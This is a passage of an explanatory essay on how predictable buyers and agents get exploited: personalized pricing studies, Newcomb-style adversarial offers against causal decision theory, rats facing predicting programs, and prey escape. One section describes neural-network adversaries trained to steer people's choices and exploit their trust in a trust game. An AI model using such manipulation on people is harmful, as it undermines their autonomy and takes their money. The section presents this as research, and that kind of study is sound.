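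Looking ahead protects customers even more if the seller can't commit to future prices. Suppose all high-value customers would accept some first price above $4. Anyone who refused it must then be a low-value customer, so the seller would offer that person $4 next time. But then a high-value customer would do better by refusing too, so no first price above $4 can completely separate the two groups. In this example, the seller does best by charging everyone $4 on the first visit and $10 on the second. He averages $9 per customer, a dollar less than a seller who keeps no records.

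Economists call this the *ratchet effect*. People avoid showing what they could pay or do because doing well under today's terms brings harsher terms tomorrow. Laffont and Tirole (1988) study it in contracts where one party revises the other's incentives after seeing its performance. They prove that no first-period scheme gets agents at every level of ability to reveal that ability, and that the result is much *pooling*, where agents with different abilities behave alike.

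In the delivery example, the seller's original plan beats a flat $10 only if more than three quarters of customers don't look ahead. Acquisti and Varian point out that these customers may simply find it too much trouble to delete cookies, the small files a website uses to recognize a returning browser. They also find that keeping records can be profitable, even with farsighted customers, if the seller uses the records to offer a service that high-value customers particularly like, such as one-click ordering.

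The same issue arises when one firm sells its customer list to another. Taylor (2004), in *Consumer privacy and the market for customer information*, finds that the effect on welfare depends critically on whether consumers anticipate the sale and on how strongly demand responds to price. *Strategic Responses to Personalized Pricing and Demand for Privacy* (2023) reports an experiment and concludes that consumers need both to know how firms use their data and to have control over it, and that having only one could harm them.

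### What happens when real sellers know more

A seller rarely knows a buyer's exact value, and his partial knowledge can help buyers. If values are again spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the seller learns only whether *v* is above or below 0.5, his best price is still 0.5 for the upper group but drops to 0.25 for the lower group. Buyers with values between 0.25 and 0.5 now buy the item, and nobody pays more than before. A buyer's expected gain rises from 0.125 to about 0.156, and the seller earns more too. If he then learns *v* exactly, the buyer's gain falls to zero.

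The best field evidence comes from ZipRecruiter, an online recruiting service that charged small companies $99 a month. Dubé and Misra (2022), in *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare*, ran two randomized experiments with the company. In the first, in August and September 2015, 7,867 prospective customers each saw one of ten prices between $19 and $399. Dubé and Misra used the customers' decisions, and what they had said about their companies and vacancies when registering, to estimate how different kinds of customer respond to price. They estimated that the most profitable single price was $327. The most profitable personalized prices ranged from $126 to $6,292, and 63 percent of them were below $327.

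On these estimates, switching from $327 to personalized prices would raise revenue per prospective customer by 19 percent, from $39.01 to $46.57. Average consumer surplus would fall by 25 percent, from about $95 to $71, so customers would lose roughly three times as much as the seller gained. Most customers, especially smaller companies, would still benefit, but those willing to pay the most would lose heavily.

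The second experiment, in October and November 2015, tested the prices on new customers. Some saw $99, some saw $249, and some saw a personalized price that ZipRecruiter had capped at $499. Revenue per prospective customer was $22.57, $37.79 and $41.59 respectively. The advantage of personalized prices over $249 was not quite statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.069). The cap kept estimated consumer surplus only 2 percent below its level at $327, and revenue was still about 8 percent higher.

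Whether customers gained depends on which price is used for comparison. Nearly 70 percent of the personalized group saw a price below $327, but nobody saw one below the old $99. Compared with the $249 that ZipRecruiter actually adopted, capped personalization would have cut consumer surplus by about 11 percent. The surplus figures come from a model of demand, since the experiments could record who bought at a given price but not how much more they would have paid.

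Dubé and Misra give three reasons why customers, who supplied the information themselves, probably didn't lie. ZipRecruiter showed prices only after registration, so few customers would have known that prices differed. A false description would have brought them less suitable job applicants. And the pricing formula used 133 variables, too many for a customer to work out which answers would lower her price. Giving the company less information would not reliably have helped customers. All of the personalized schemes left them with less surplus than the best single price, but some schemes that used less information were worse for them than schemes that used more.

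Evidence from taxi rides in Prague suggests that a seller's power to set prices can matter much more than what he knows about buyers. In *Personalized Pricing and the Value of Time*, Buchholz, Doval, Kastl and colleagues (2025) studied Liftago, a platform on which drivers bid for each ride and passengers choose among the bids. Their summary in Microeconomic Insights, *Does Personalized Pricing Improve or Harm Welfare?*, reports data on 1.9 million ride requests from 114,000 riders. Because riders appear repeatedly in the data, the researchers could estimate how sensitive each one was to price and to waiting. They then simulated what would happen on the busiest route in the evening if the platform set the prices itself.

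Consumer surplus would fall by 33 percent if the platform replaced the auction with prices that ignored riders' individual preferences. Personalizing those prices would reduce it by only another 2.25 percent. With personalization, rides would be slightly cheaper on average, more people would take them, and 62.5 percent of riders would be better off. Surplus would nearly triple for the riders most sensitive to price and waiting, and fall by about half for the least sensitive. Buchholz and colleagues didn't test these prices on real passengers.

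Some of these gains may come at the expense of other sellers. Matsushima (2026), in *Monopolistic personalized pricing with a data advantage and cross-market harm*, models consumers who spend one budget in two markets. If personalized prices lead them to buy more in one, they have less to spend in the other, and total surplus falls when budgets are tight enough. Because most firms don't run experiments that economists can use, *Price Discrimination and Revealed Consumer Welfare* (2026) derives the largest and smallest changes in consumer surplus that are consistent with ordinary market data.

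*When Agents Shop for You* (2026) identifies another way for sellers to learn what buyers would pay. An AI shopping agent that stays faithful to its user's persona may reveal this through its behavior during the purchase, so the seller doesn't need cookies or a browsing history. An agent that represents its user consistently can therefore cost her money.

### Exploitation or a worse share

A buyer who pays exactly what a good is worth to her is no worse off than if she had bought nothing. A critique of personalized pricing in The Sling gives the example of someone who would pay up to $2.65 for a dozen eggs and is charged $2.65, which leaves her indifferent between the eggs and the cash. The critique objects because only the company gains. She still differs from the cyclic trader, who ends up worse off than when she started.

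Exploitation, as defined earlier, requires that the buyer had an available policy that would have avoided the loss. The seller exploited her if she could have hidden her value or committed to a low threshold. If she could do neither, she got the worst possible share of a gain from trade but was not exploited. The same test applies to a seller who earns one cent from an item worth a dollar to the buyer. He could perhaps have posted a fixed price before she made her commitment, in which case she exploited him.

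The cyclic trader could have kept her money by refusing every swap, whatever the dealer did. No policy guarantees the buyer a gain, because a seller who has irrevocably posted a price of *v* won't respond to any threat. The buyer's loss therefore depends on what the seller knows, who can commit first, and whether the other side believes the commitment.

The short-sighted customer who pays $10 twice for deliveries is a clearer case of exploitation. Because the seller had already fixed his plan, she could have gained $6 by refusing his first offer. Her preferences were consistent, but she wrongly believed that buying today would not affect tomorrow's price. The ZipRecruiter customers who faced prices above $327 could not avoid them as easily. To do so by misdescribing their companies, they would have had to guess which lies would lower their price and accept worse job applicants. For most of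 them, "a worse share" seems the better description.

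## A causal decision theorist facing a seller who predicts it

A seller who can predict a buyer's choices may be able to take money from her even if she wants only money and understands what he is doing. Whether he succeeds depends on which degrees of belief she uses to calculate expected utility. If someone arranged the state of the world after predicting her choice, that choice is evidence about the state, and philosophers disagree about whether her calculation should include that evidence.

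The standard test is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick first discussed in print in 1969. Before the agent chooses, a predictor puts $1,000,000 in an opaque box if he predicts that she will take only that box. He leaves it empty if he predicts that she will also take a transparent box containing $1,000. Suppose he is right 90 percent of the time, whichever choice she makes. *Evidential decision theory* (EDT) weights each outcome by how likely she thinks it is given her act, so taking one box is worth $900,000 and taking both is worth $101,000. *Causal decision theory* (CDT) evaluates an act only by what it can bring about. She can't change what is already in the opaque box, and taking both boxes gets her $1,000 more whatever it contains, so a causal decision theorist takes both. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, a good decision aims to produce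 a good outcome rather than evidence of one.

### Two boxes at a dollar each

Causal theorists tend to leave Newcomb's problem with less money than evidential theorists, but they still gain $1,000. In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) looked for a case in which a causal theorist loses money even though she could have walked away.

In their *Adversarial Offer*, a seller has two boxes for sale at $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. Yesterday he predicted what she would do and put $3 in each box that he predicted she would not take. Both of them believe that his prediction is right with probability 0.75, and she has no way of randomizing that he can't foresee. The buyer's gain or loss is:

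| Buyer's choice | He predicted box 1 | He predicted box 2 | He predicted neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes box 1 | −$1 | +$2 | +$2 |
| Takes box 2 | +$2 | −$1 | +$2 |
| Takes neither | $0 | $0 | $0 |

If she buys a box for $1, there is a 0.75 probability that the seller predicted her choice and left that box empty. Otherwise it contains $3. His average profit per sale is therefore $1 − 0.25 × $3 = $0.25.

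Let *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₀ be the causal theorist's degrees of belief, before she decides, that the seller predicted box 1, box 2 or neither, so that they add up to 1. In her view, box 1 contains money with probability *p*₀ + *p*₂ and box 2 with probability *p*₀ + *p*₁. These two probabilities add up to 1 + *p*₀, so at least one of them is ½ or more. That box is worth at least ½ × $3 = $1.50 to her and costs $1, so she expects to gain at least 50 cents by buying it.

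Once she has paid, she agrees with the seller that the box is probably empty, because her choice is evidence that it is. She now values the box at 75 cents. She could have foreseen that she would regret buying it.

Collecting more evidence about the seller would not help her either. She already knows how accurate the seller is, unlike a player of matching pennies who wrongly thinks her opponent is guessing at random. However often she finds an empty box, she knows that at least one of the next two will be full, so she will always think at least one of them is worth buying.

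The seller doesn't need to know more than the buyer does. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that an outside predictor could fill the boxes and hand them to the seller sealed. The seller would still profit, because the contents already depend on the forecast of the buyer's choice.

### Paying to avoid the offer

An average loss is a weaker objection to causal decision theory than a certain loss, because the two theories give different rules for calculating averages. Oesterheld and Conitzer use the same boxes to build a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that guarantees a loss.

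Letting the buyer return her box for a small fee may not be enough to guarantee that she loses money. If she bought the box, she would regret it and pay the fee, ending up with a sure loss. But she knows the rules in advance, so she may not buy a box she expects to return.

Their version puts the extra choice before the offer. The seller makes his prediction on Sunday and will present the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday he tells the buyer he will not present them if she pays him 20 cents. She cannot commit on Monday to what she will do on Tuesday.

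On Monday, a causal theorist treats her Tuesday choice like any other future event. She expects to buy a box, and whichever one she buys, she gives it a 0.25 probability of containing $3, for an average loss of 25 cents. She therefore pays 20 cents instead, although she could have refused both offers and lost nothing.

The Monday offer makes her loss certain, but the seller would rather she didn't pay, since he would earn 5 cents more on average by selling her a box. Which theory she follows on Monday doesn't matter much, because an evidential theorist who knew that she would follow CDT on Tuesday would also pay the 20 cents to protect herself from her later choice.

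### How accurate the seller must be

A causal theorist might reply that nobody can predict her well enough. Suppose that the seller's forecast is right with probability *a* and that he puts a prize of *X* dollars, instead of $3, in each box he expects her to leave. The same reasoning as before shows that she values one of the boxes at *X*/2 or more, so she will certainly buy if *X* is above 2. The seller pays out *X* with probability 1 − *a*, so he profits on average if *X* is below 1/(1 − *a*). He therefore needs a prize such that

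2 < *X* < 1/(1 − *a*).

Such a prize exists whenever *a* is greater than ½. At an accuracy of 75 percent, any prize between $2 and $4 works. At 55 percent, the prize must be between $2 and about $2.22. If it is $2.10, he then earns 5.5 cents per sale, while she expects to gain at least 5 cents.

A seller who chose at random which box to fill would be right half the time about a buyer who always takes one. The causal theorist is safe only if the seller can't do better than that. Oesterheld and Conitzer doubt that many people are so unpredictable, and point to an online rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly won 61 percent more often than it lost over some 2.2 million rounds. If the buyer were a deterministic computer program and the seller had read its code, he could predict its choice exactly.

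### The protection of a coin

If the buyer has a fair coin that the seller can't predict, she can flip it to choose her box. Whichever box he has filled, she gets it half the time, so she gains ½ × $3 − $1 = $0.50 on average and he loses the same amount. Unlike the dealer who sold swaps to the cyclic trader, this seller loses $2 whenever he guesses wrong.

Orthodox CDT doesn't require her to use the coin, however. If she thinks box 1 contains money with probability 0.6 and box 2 with probability 0.4, she values them at 80 and 20 cents above their price. Tossing the coin is worth the average, 50 cents, so she takes box 1. If she thinks the boxes are equally good, she is indifferent to the coin, as in matching pennies, and may choose by a rule the seller knows. The seller can also break the tie by adding a cent to box 1.

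The seller can also try to punish the buyer for tossing a coin. Even if he can't predict how it will land, he might be able to predict that she will toss it, and leave both boxes empty when he does. This is not fully reliable, because if she thinks there is at least a one-in-three chance that he expects her to randomize, she no longer has to value either box above its price, and she may decline to buy.

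Watching the buyer is more effective. Suppose the seller fills the boxes as usual but can empty both if he sees her toss a coin. Tossing it would then cause her to buy an empty box, which a causal decision theorist does take into account. So she doesn't toss it, buys the box she thinks is better, and loses 25 cents on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer see no reason to think that detecting a decision to randomize is less realistic than predicting a decision to take box 1.

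### Changing causal theory

Some causal theorists also test whether an option is *ratifiable*, meaning that it still looks best, by the causal calculation, to an agent who knows she will choose it. Taking both boxes is ratifiable in Newcomb's problem, but no option is ratifiable in the Adversarial Offer without a coin. If the buyer knows she will take box 1, then box 2 probably has the money and she would rather buy that. If she knows she will decline, both boxes probably have money and she would rather buy one. If she can toss a coin that the seller can't predict, taking each box half the time is ratifiable. This option stops being ratifiable if the seller leaves both boxes empty whenever he foresees a coin toss, because a buyer who knows she will toss the coin would then rather buy nothing.

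A second proposal is that the buyer choose a whole policy, so that on Tuesday she follows the plan she would have committed herself to on Monday if she could. Buying nothing is certain to leave her 20 cents better off than paying to opt out, so she no longer opts out. But the seller has already made his prediction by Monday, so her causal calculation still favors a plan to buy one of the boxes. She avoids a certain loss of 20 cents but loses 25 cents on average.

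She could avoid both losses by choosing her plan before the seller examined her, when it could still influence his prediction. But it is hard to say how early she should choose it. Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine an agent who decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, has her brain scanned on Friday and faces Newcomb's problem on Saturday. If the agent must follow the plan she would have made at her first decision, she takes one box on Saturday, but only because somebody offered her a peppermint on Thursday. It is also unclear whose plan counts if the buyer's spouse makes the Monday decision from their joint account.

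A third proposal lets the buyer consider several probability distributions reasonable rather than one, including one on which box 1 is probably empty and another on which box 2 is. If she judges each option by the distribution that is worst for it, either box looks like a bad purchase and she declines. She still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because doing so gets her $1,000 more on every distribution.

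Her caution also affects bets with no predictor in them. Suppose she can buy one of two $1 tickets. One pays $3 if it rains tomorrow, and the other pays $3 if it doesn't. An expected-utility maximizer, whether causal or evidential, gives rain a single probability, and whatever it is, at least one ticket is worth at least 50 cents more than it costs. If the cautious buyer considers every chance of rain from 20 to 80 percent reasonable, she refuses both tickets, so the caution that protects her from the seller does so by making her stop maximizing expected utility.

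Causal theorists can also keep their decision rule and change the agent's beliefs about where she is. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, consider an agent who thinks she may be a simulation the predictor is running to find out what she will do. In Newcomb's problem, if she gives this a probability of one half, a causal calculation favors taking one box by $499,500, because taking one box in the simulation causes the predictor to fill it.

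The idea helps less with the Adversarial Offer if the buyer can't randomize. Suppose the seller simulates her perfectly and she means to decline. If she is the simulation, buying a box changes nothing, since the real buyer will decline anyway. If she is the real buyer, both boxes are full and buying one gains her $2. So she still wants to buy, and she abandons her plan to decline. Cooper and colleagues let their agents randomize, and acknowledge that the version of CDT they use works badly when agents can't.

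### Declining in full view

The evidential theorist loses no money. Given that she buys a box, it contains money with probability 0.25, so she expects to lose 25 cents by buying either one. She therefore declines both boxes and the Monday offer.

The seller can know the evidential buyer's tastes, her decision theory and her next move and still earn nothing from her. If he predicts her perfectly, he puts $3 in each box because he knows that she won't buy either. A causal theorist will find this frustrating, since she walks away from $6 that she could tell was there. But if she were disposed to buy one of the boxes, that box would probably be empty.

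She can keep using the coin. If the seller can't predict the toss, she gains 50 cents on average, so she strictly prefers tossing it to declining. If he starts leaving the boxes empty for people who toss coins, she goes back to declining.

### Replies from causal theorists

Schwarz, in *More troublesome sequential choices*, denies that a causal theorist should buy a box. Oesterheld and Conitzer have the buyer use the beliefs she held before deliberating. Schwarz prefers a version of CDT in which an option must have the highest expected utility at the moment of choice, when the buyer already knows what she is inclined to do. No option in the Adversarial Offer does, so she should remain undecided. If the seller can't foresee how her indecision will end, she makes a profit on average and does better than an evidential theorist who declines.

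If he can foresee it, no choice is stable, and neither is any state of indecision. Schwarz thinks that declining is then intuitively better than buying, but can also understand the view that no option is permitted and none forbidden. On that view, CDT would not recommend the loss, but it would give a predictable buyer no advice about how to avoid it.

Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, gives a reason to expect such indecision to be hard to predict. In his example, *Newcomb insurance*, the agent first faces Newcomb's boxes and then bets on whether the predictor was right. When a causal theorist compares complete plans for both stages, leaning toward one plan makes another look better. Neal imagines her pressing a button that switches her tentative choice back and forth until a hidden timer runs out. Her final choice is effectively random, although she never decided to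 randomize. The problem requires a predictor who is right more than 75 percent of the time, and Neal argues that the predictor could achieve this only by simulating her thoughts in detail, which is beyond present technology.

The buyer in the Adversarial Offer may dither in the same way, but her seller needs to predict her choice correctly only slightly more than half the time. A weak habit, such as tending to settle on the box she considered first, would let him do that.

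Other replies concern the *Frustrater*, a close relative of the Adversarial Offer from Spencer and Wells's *Why Take Both Boxes?*. An agent may take box A, box B or an envelope containing $40. A predictor has put a total of $100 in the boxes. If he expects her to take one box, he puts all the money in the other, and if he expects her to take the envelope, he puts $50 in each box. For a causal decision theorist, the causal values of the two boxes always add up to $100, so at least one is worth $50 or more and she passes up the envelope. She will probably end up with an empty box. Spencer and Wells conclude that the usual dominance argument for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem is unsound, but they defend taking both boxes on other grounds.

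Spencer's *An argument against causal decision theory* adds an earlier choice between a room where the agent gets $35 and a room where she faces the Frustrater. A causal theorist takes the $35 because she knows how she will choose in the second room, even though that room contains an envelope with $40. Spencer argues that a rational agent never needs to protect herself from her own later choices in this way.

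Spencer does not think a sure loss by itself proves irrationality, however. He discusses a version of Newcomb insurance in which one sequence of choices guarantees a gain of $25 and another guarantees a loss of $15, and a causal theorist may well take the second. He compares her earlier and later selves to the players in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does what is best for herself and both end up worse off. He finds neither choice irrational. This weakens the Monday offer as a refutation of CDT, but the original Adversarial Offer involves only one decision, so the comparison between earlier and later selves does not apply to it.

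Risk aversion might also protect the causal theorist. Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, applies a theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak. An agent values an option by starting with its worst outcome and adding each possible improvement, multiplied by a function *r* of the probability of getting at least that much. A cautious agent might use *r*(*p*) = *p*². If she thinks it 50 percent likely that the Frustrater predicted the envelope and 25 percent likely for each box, either box is worth 31.25 to her, less than the envelope, so she takes the envelope.

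In the Adversarial Offer, the same function gives a box that is equally likely to be full or empty a value of −1 + 0.25 × 3 = −0.25, so the cautious buyer declines. But the seller can tempt her at those odds by raising the prize above $4, and he can do so profitably if he is right more than 75 percent of the time. With an accuracy of 90 percent and a prize of $5, she buys a box and he earns 50 cents on average. She will also buy if she becomes confident that he has predicted she will decline, because both boxes then appear to be worth more than their price.

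### Letters to an evidential theorist

Evidential theorists also face adversaries, such as the letter writer in *XOR blackmail*. Oesterheld and Conitzer, citing Levinstein and Soares, list this case among those in which EDT recommends different things at different times. "XOR" stands for "exclusive or", which means that exactly one of two statements is true.

A homeowner has heard a rumor that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest blackmailer knows whether the rumor is true and can predict how she would respond to a letter. He writes to her only if the house has no termites and she will pay him $1,000, or it has termites and she will not pay. The letter explains all this. If she pays, she can infer that the house has no termites, and if she refuses, she can infer that it does. An evidential decision theorist therefore pays, while a causal decision theorist refuses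 because paying can't remove termites.

Suppose that one house in ten has termites. A homeowner who would pay receives the letter whenever her house is sound, so the blackmailer gets $900 from her on average. A homeowner who would refuse never pays him anything and has termites just as often. The evidential theorist can point out that nearly all the people who receive the letter and pay turn out to have sound houses, but this is only because the blackmailer doesn't write to payers whose houses have termites. If the homeowner could bind herself before any letter arrived, committing to refuse would be the better choice by EDT's own standard.

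In *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, Weatherson (2024) describes a game in which an evidential decision theorist loses by giving information away. She sees how a fair coin lands and publicly announces "Up" or "Down". A second player, who has predicted her strategy but hasn't seen the coin, then guesses how it landed. After heads, every theory tells her to say "Up". After tails, an evidential theorist says "Down", because she gets 44 if he has predicted that and would average 34 if he had predicted "Up". But he can then infer the coin's result from what she says, and she averages 42 over both results. An agent who follows Dmitri Gallow's version of causal decision theory always says "Up", so the second player learns nothing about the coin. She averages 127, mostly because she gets 400 when the coin lands heads and he guesses tails.

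Weatherson argues that nobody can settle the dispute by asking which theory earns more in a chosen example, because for almost any two theories, each earns more in some examples. He doesn't conclude that EDT is wrong. The evidential theorist would do better in his game if the prize were less than 60 instead of 400.

### Coherence, theory or forecast

In the Adversarial Offer, the causal buyer always prefers more money to less, and on Tuesday she maximizes expected money as CDT calculates it, so her preferences are not at fault. A causal buyer and an evidential buyer can both satisfy the four conditions on preferences and still disagree about whether to buy a box, because the conditions don't cover whether a buyer should treat her choice as evidence.

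Her choices look incoherent only when considered across both days. She ends up 20 cents poorer for certain when she could have kept what she had, which is worse under any utility function that increases with money. She would reply that she never had the choice between these outcomes, because on Monday she could only pay or wait, and she knew what she would do if she waited. Her inconsistency is in how she values the same purchase. She expects it to lose her 25 cents when she considers it on Monday, to gain her 50 cents or more while she is choosing, and to lose her money again once she has paid.

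The seller needs both a forecast and a buyer whose decision rule ignores what his forecast implies about the box she picks. Predictability alone doesn't explain the loss either, since an evidential buyer with the same tastes can be just as predictable and lose nothing. Oesterheld and Conitzer call the Adversarial Offer "a devastating counterexample" to orthodox CDT. That seems fair for the version that relies on beliefs from before deliberation, but too harsh for Schwarz's version. EDT still isn't safe in general, because the blackmailer exploits the same inference that protects the evidential buyer from the seller.

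Such a seller also does not reliably push buyers toward coherence. A buyer who switches to EDT declines the boxes and remains an expected-utility maximizer. But some buyers who don't maximize expected utility decline them too. One is a buyer who judges each option by its worst probabilities. Another is a buyer who squares her probabilities, which can give her the preferences of the Allais paradox. She declines at least while the prize is $3 and she thinks the boxes equally likely to be full. Since none of the three buys, the seller gives none of them a reason to become more coherent.

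## Rats, people and prey facing opponents that predict them

The seller in the Adversarial Offer could profit from predictions that were right only slightly more than half the time. Neuroscientists have written programs that predict real animals' choices at least that accurately, and have rewarded the animals only when the prediction was wrong.

Tervo, Proskurin and colleagues (2014), in *Behavioral Variability through Stochastic Choice and Its Gating by Anterior Cingulate Cortex*, had rats play a version of matching pennies. On each trial, a hungry rat went from a central port to a port on its left or right. A program searched the rat's earlier choices and rewards for patterns and predicted which side it would pick. The rat got a reward only if it went to the other side. A rat that chose sides at random with equal odds would earn a reward on half its trials, however good the program was.

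Each rat faced one of three programs. Competitor 1 tracked what the rat tended to do after each recent sequence of choices and rewards, but acted on a tendency only if its strength passed a threshold. Competitor 2 used the same method without the threshold, so it acted on slight tendencies too. Competitor 3 used boosting, a machine-learning method that combines many weak trends into one strong prediction.

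How predictable the rats were depended on which program was predicting them. In their first session against competitor 1, they earned a reward on 41.6 percent of trials, compared with the 50 percent they would have earned by choosing at random. Tervo and colleagues then replayed the same choices against the other two programs and found that the rats would have earned a reward on 34.4 percent of trials against competitor 2 and 30.6 percent against competitor 3.

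Rats that actually faced the stronger programs did better than this. Their choices contained fewer patterns, so they earned rewards in their first session at about the same rate as the rats facing competitor 1.

### Out-predicting the predictor

With practice, some rats earned rewards against competitor 1 at rates of up to 60 percent, too far above the 50 percent expected from random choice to be luck. Tervo and colleagues conclude that these rats had learned something about how the program made its predictions and used that knowledge to choose the side the program had not predicted.

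A rat doesn't need to understand much to do this. Suppose the program makes a firm prediction on one trial in five and guesses at random on the rest. A rat that can recognize the firm predictions wins all of those trials and half of the others, or 60 percent overall.

A rat can earn more by out-predicting its opponent than by randomizing, but this is riskier because its choices then depend on earlier trials, and a better program can learn that pattern.

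Against competitor 3, the rats averaged about 48 percent, slightly but reliably less than the 50 percent expected from random choices. They might have been using a very complicated strategy or have stopped using their experience of the game altogether. To find out which, Tervo and colleagues changed the game without signaling the change to the rats.

### The price of randomness

In the new game, the rat earned a reward every time it completed a hidden pattern, usually left-left-right. Other choices earned an occasional reward, to give the rats a weak reason to stay unpredictable. Choosing at random earned a reward on about 16 percent of choices, and repeating the pattern perfectly earned one on 33 percent.

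Eight rats switched to this game after playing competitor 2. By their third session they were earning 23.75 percent, about as much as rats with more than 15 sessions of training. Sixteen rats that switched after playing competitor 3 earned only 14.5 percent in their third session, no better than chance. Both groups had stumbled on the pattern about equally often in the first session, so the rats from competitor 3 had been rewarded for it but had not learned from those rewards.

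These rats might still have been learning, but searching among so many possible patterns that they hadn't found the right one. Tervo and colleagues tested this explanation with simulated learners that remembered up to six earlier steps. None could match both the rats' success against competitor 3 and their poor performance on the hidden pattern, unless the researchers withheld information about rewards in the second game.

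Experiments on the rats' brains supported the same conclusion. The anterior cingulate cortex, near the front of the brain, probably helps an animal model how its surroundings work. Temporarily silencing it in rats that had learned the hidden pattern cut their reward rate from 25.1 to 16.7 percent. Silencing it made no difference in rats facing competitor 3, and it raised the reward rate from 44.5 to 47.6 percent in rats facing competitor 2. The attempts of the rats facing competitor 2 to model their opponent had therefore been reducing their rewards.

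The rats from competitor 3 could still learn, however. When Tervo and colleagues reduced this region's input from cells that release noradrenaline, a chemical messenger in the brain, the rats found the hidden pattern and earned 22.2 percent by the third session. Increasing the same input in rats from competitor 2 stopped them from finding it.

Random choice was a good defense against competitor 3, earning the rats about 17 more rewards per hundred trials than the choices of the rats from competitor 1 would have. In the game with the hidden pattern, it earned them about nine fewer rewards per hundred trials than the rats from competitor 2 got. Tervo and colleagues compare the rats' state to learned helplessness, in which an animal that has repeatedly failed to influence events stops trying, even when it could succeed.

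None of this makes the rats' preferences inconsistent. In the second game, a rat that had earlier played competitor 3 was still choosing as a maximizer might if convinced that no pattern could increase its reward. Its mistake was failing to notice that the game had changed.

### People who randomize after losing

People also alternate between modeling an opponent and choosing at random, but they can switch from one round to the next. In *Balancing model-based and memory-free action selection under competitive pressure* (Kikumoto and Mayr, 2019), students played a game in which a "fox" wins by making the same choice as a "rabbit" and the rabbit wins by making a different one. In most of the experiments, the opponent was a program that changed its choice at a fixed rate between 20 and 80 percent, regardless of what the student did.

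A student playing the fox could exploit a rabbit that usually switches. After a match, the fox should switch too. After a miss, it should stay put, because the rabbit will probably move to the fox's location. This rule wins 80 percent of rounds against a rabbit that switches 80 percent of the time.

After a win, the students adjusted to how often their opponent switched. After a loss, they switched about half the time, almost regardless of the opponent. Giving them more time between rounds made no difference. They also didn't consistently make more errors in carrying out their choices after a loss, so they were probably not just flustered. In one experiment, the researchers recorded electrical activity from the students' scalps. After a loss, the signal at first carried information about the opponent's habits, but nearly all of that information was gone within about 400 milliseconds.

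This randomness gave the students no protection against simulated opponents that weren't trying to predict them, and they won less often because of it. Against the opponent that switches 80 percent of the time, a player who always follows the best rule wins 80 percent of rounds, but one who follows it after each win and tosses a coin after each loss wins about 71 percent. A loss was also a poor reason to give up on a model, because even the best rule loses one round in five against this opponent.

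The pattern was similar when 94 of the students played each other in pairs. The opponent's habits barely influenced a player's choice after a loss, and players who ignored those habits more after losing tended to win less often. This is only a correlation, and most of the students were probably weaker predictors than competitor 3. Kikumoto and Mayr suggest that random choice could still be a safe default against a strong opponent.

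### Steering people with rewards

An opponent that controls the rewards can try to shape a person's next choice as well as predict it. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, built programs to do this in three steps.

1. They trained a recurrent neural network, a program that carries a memory of earlier events forward, to predict people's choices in an ordinary version of a task.
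2. They used this network as a simulated person and trained a second program, the adversary, to steer it. Real people could not have played enough rounds for the training.
3. They set the adversary against new people. The network followed each person's choices and passed a summary to the adversary, which decided what the person would see next.

In the first task, people repeatedly chose between two squares and earned a cent whenever a smiley face appeared. Before each choice, the adversary decided whether each square would pay, aiming to make people choose one of them, the target, as often as possible. It had to place exactly 25 rewards on each square over the game, so it couldn't simply make the target pay more. The network had learned from 484 people, and the adversary then played 157 others, who chose the target 70 percent of the time.

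Dezfouli and colleagues ran the adversary against the simulated person to see how it did this. The adversary first rewarded the target repeatedly until the simulated person settled on it. It then placed rewards on the other square, where they would go unnoticed, and rewarded the target only now and then to save rewards for later. If the simulated person strayed, the adversary briefly rewarded the target more often. Some simulated people tended to try the other square once, find nothing and go back. For them, the adversary put a reward on the other square just after they had left it.

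These tactics were specific to how people learn. Dezfouli and colleagues trained another adversary against Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns the value of each option from rewards. This adversary got Q-learning to choose the target 73 percent of the time, but got the simulated person to choose it only 58 percent of the time. The adversary trained on human data got Q-learning to choose the target only 55 percent of the time. Each adversary was much less effective against a learner it had not been trained to exploit.

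The 70 percent figure measures the adversary's influence on people's choices, not the rewards they lost. Someone who chose the target every time would collect all 25 of its rewards. Someone who tossed a coin every time could not be steered but would also average 25 rewards, because on average the coin would pick the rewarded square half the time, wherever the adversary put the 50 rewards. To earn more, a person would have to work out when the adversary was putting rewards on the non-target square, as some of the rats did with competitor 1.

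*Attractor Inversion*, by George, Iyer and colleagues, reports that people's behavior before any manipulation predicts how easily an adversary can steer them. The 36 percent who resisted had been nearly indifferent at the start. A person with no strong leaning may resemble someone who tosses a coin, but this correlation doesn't establish that indifference protected the people who resisted.

In a second task, people had to press a key when they saw a common symbol and hold back when they saw a rare one. The adversary controlled only the timing of the rare symbols and received no information about the person playing. It still raised the average number of errors from 9.5 to 11.7 over 350 trials, partly by showing more of the rare symbols late in the task, when people in general were more likely to make mistakes.

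The third task comes closer to exploitation for money. In each of ten rounds, a person received 20 units and could send any part of them to a trustee. The experimenter tripled the amount sent, and the trustee chose how much to return. An adversary trying to earn the most repaid generously at first, cut its repayments as people came to trust it, and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a trustee that repaid at random.

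Randomizing would be as poor a defense here as it was for the cyclic trader, because the trustee can keep whatever the investor sends. The investor can protect herself by sending nothing, but then she gives up any share of the tripled money. Being predicted need not hurt her. Dezfouli and colleagues trained a second trustee to equalize the two players' earnings, and it left a smaller gap between them than random repayments did.

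### Unpredictable escape

Natural selection may have produced a similar defense in prey. In theory, if a predator approaches at a given speed, one direction of escape keeps the prey farthest from it. But if prey always fled in that direction, a predator could aim ahead of them. Prey that varied their direction might then survive more often, and the tendency to vary would spread if it was heritable. Biologists call this unpredictable movement *protean behavior*, after Proteus, the Greek god who kept changing shape to avoid capture.

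The idea is plausible partly because such variation is common. Szopa-Comley and Ioannou (2022), in *Responsive robotic prey reveal how predators adapt to predictability in escape tactics*, point to insects, crustaceans, fish, amphibians, reptiles and mammals that flee in different directions from one attack to the next. People playing predators in computer games also find erratic prey harder to hit.

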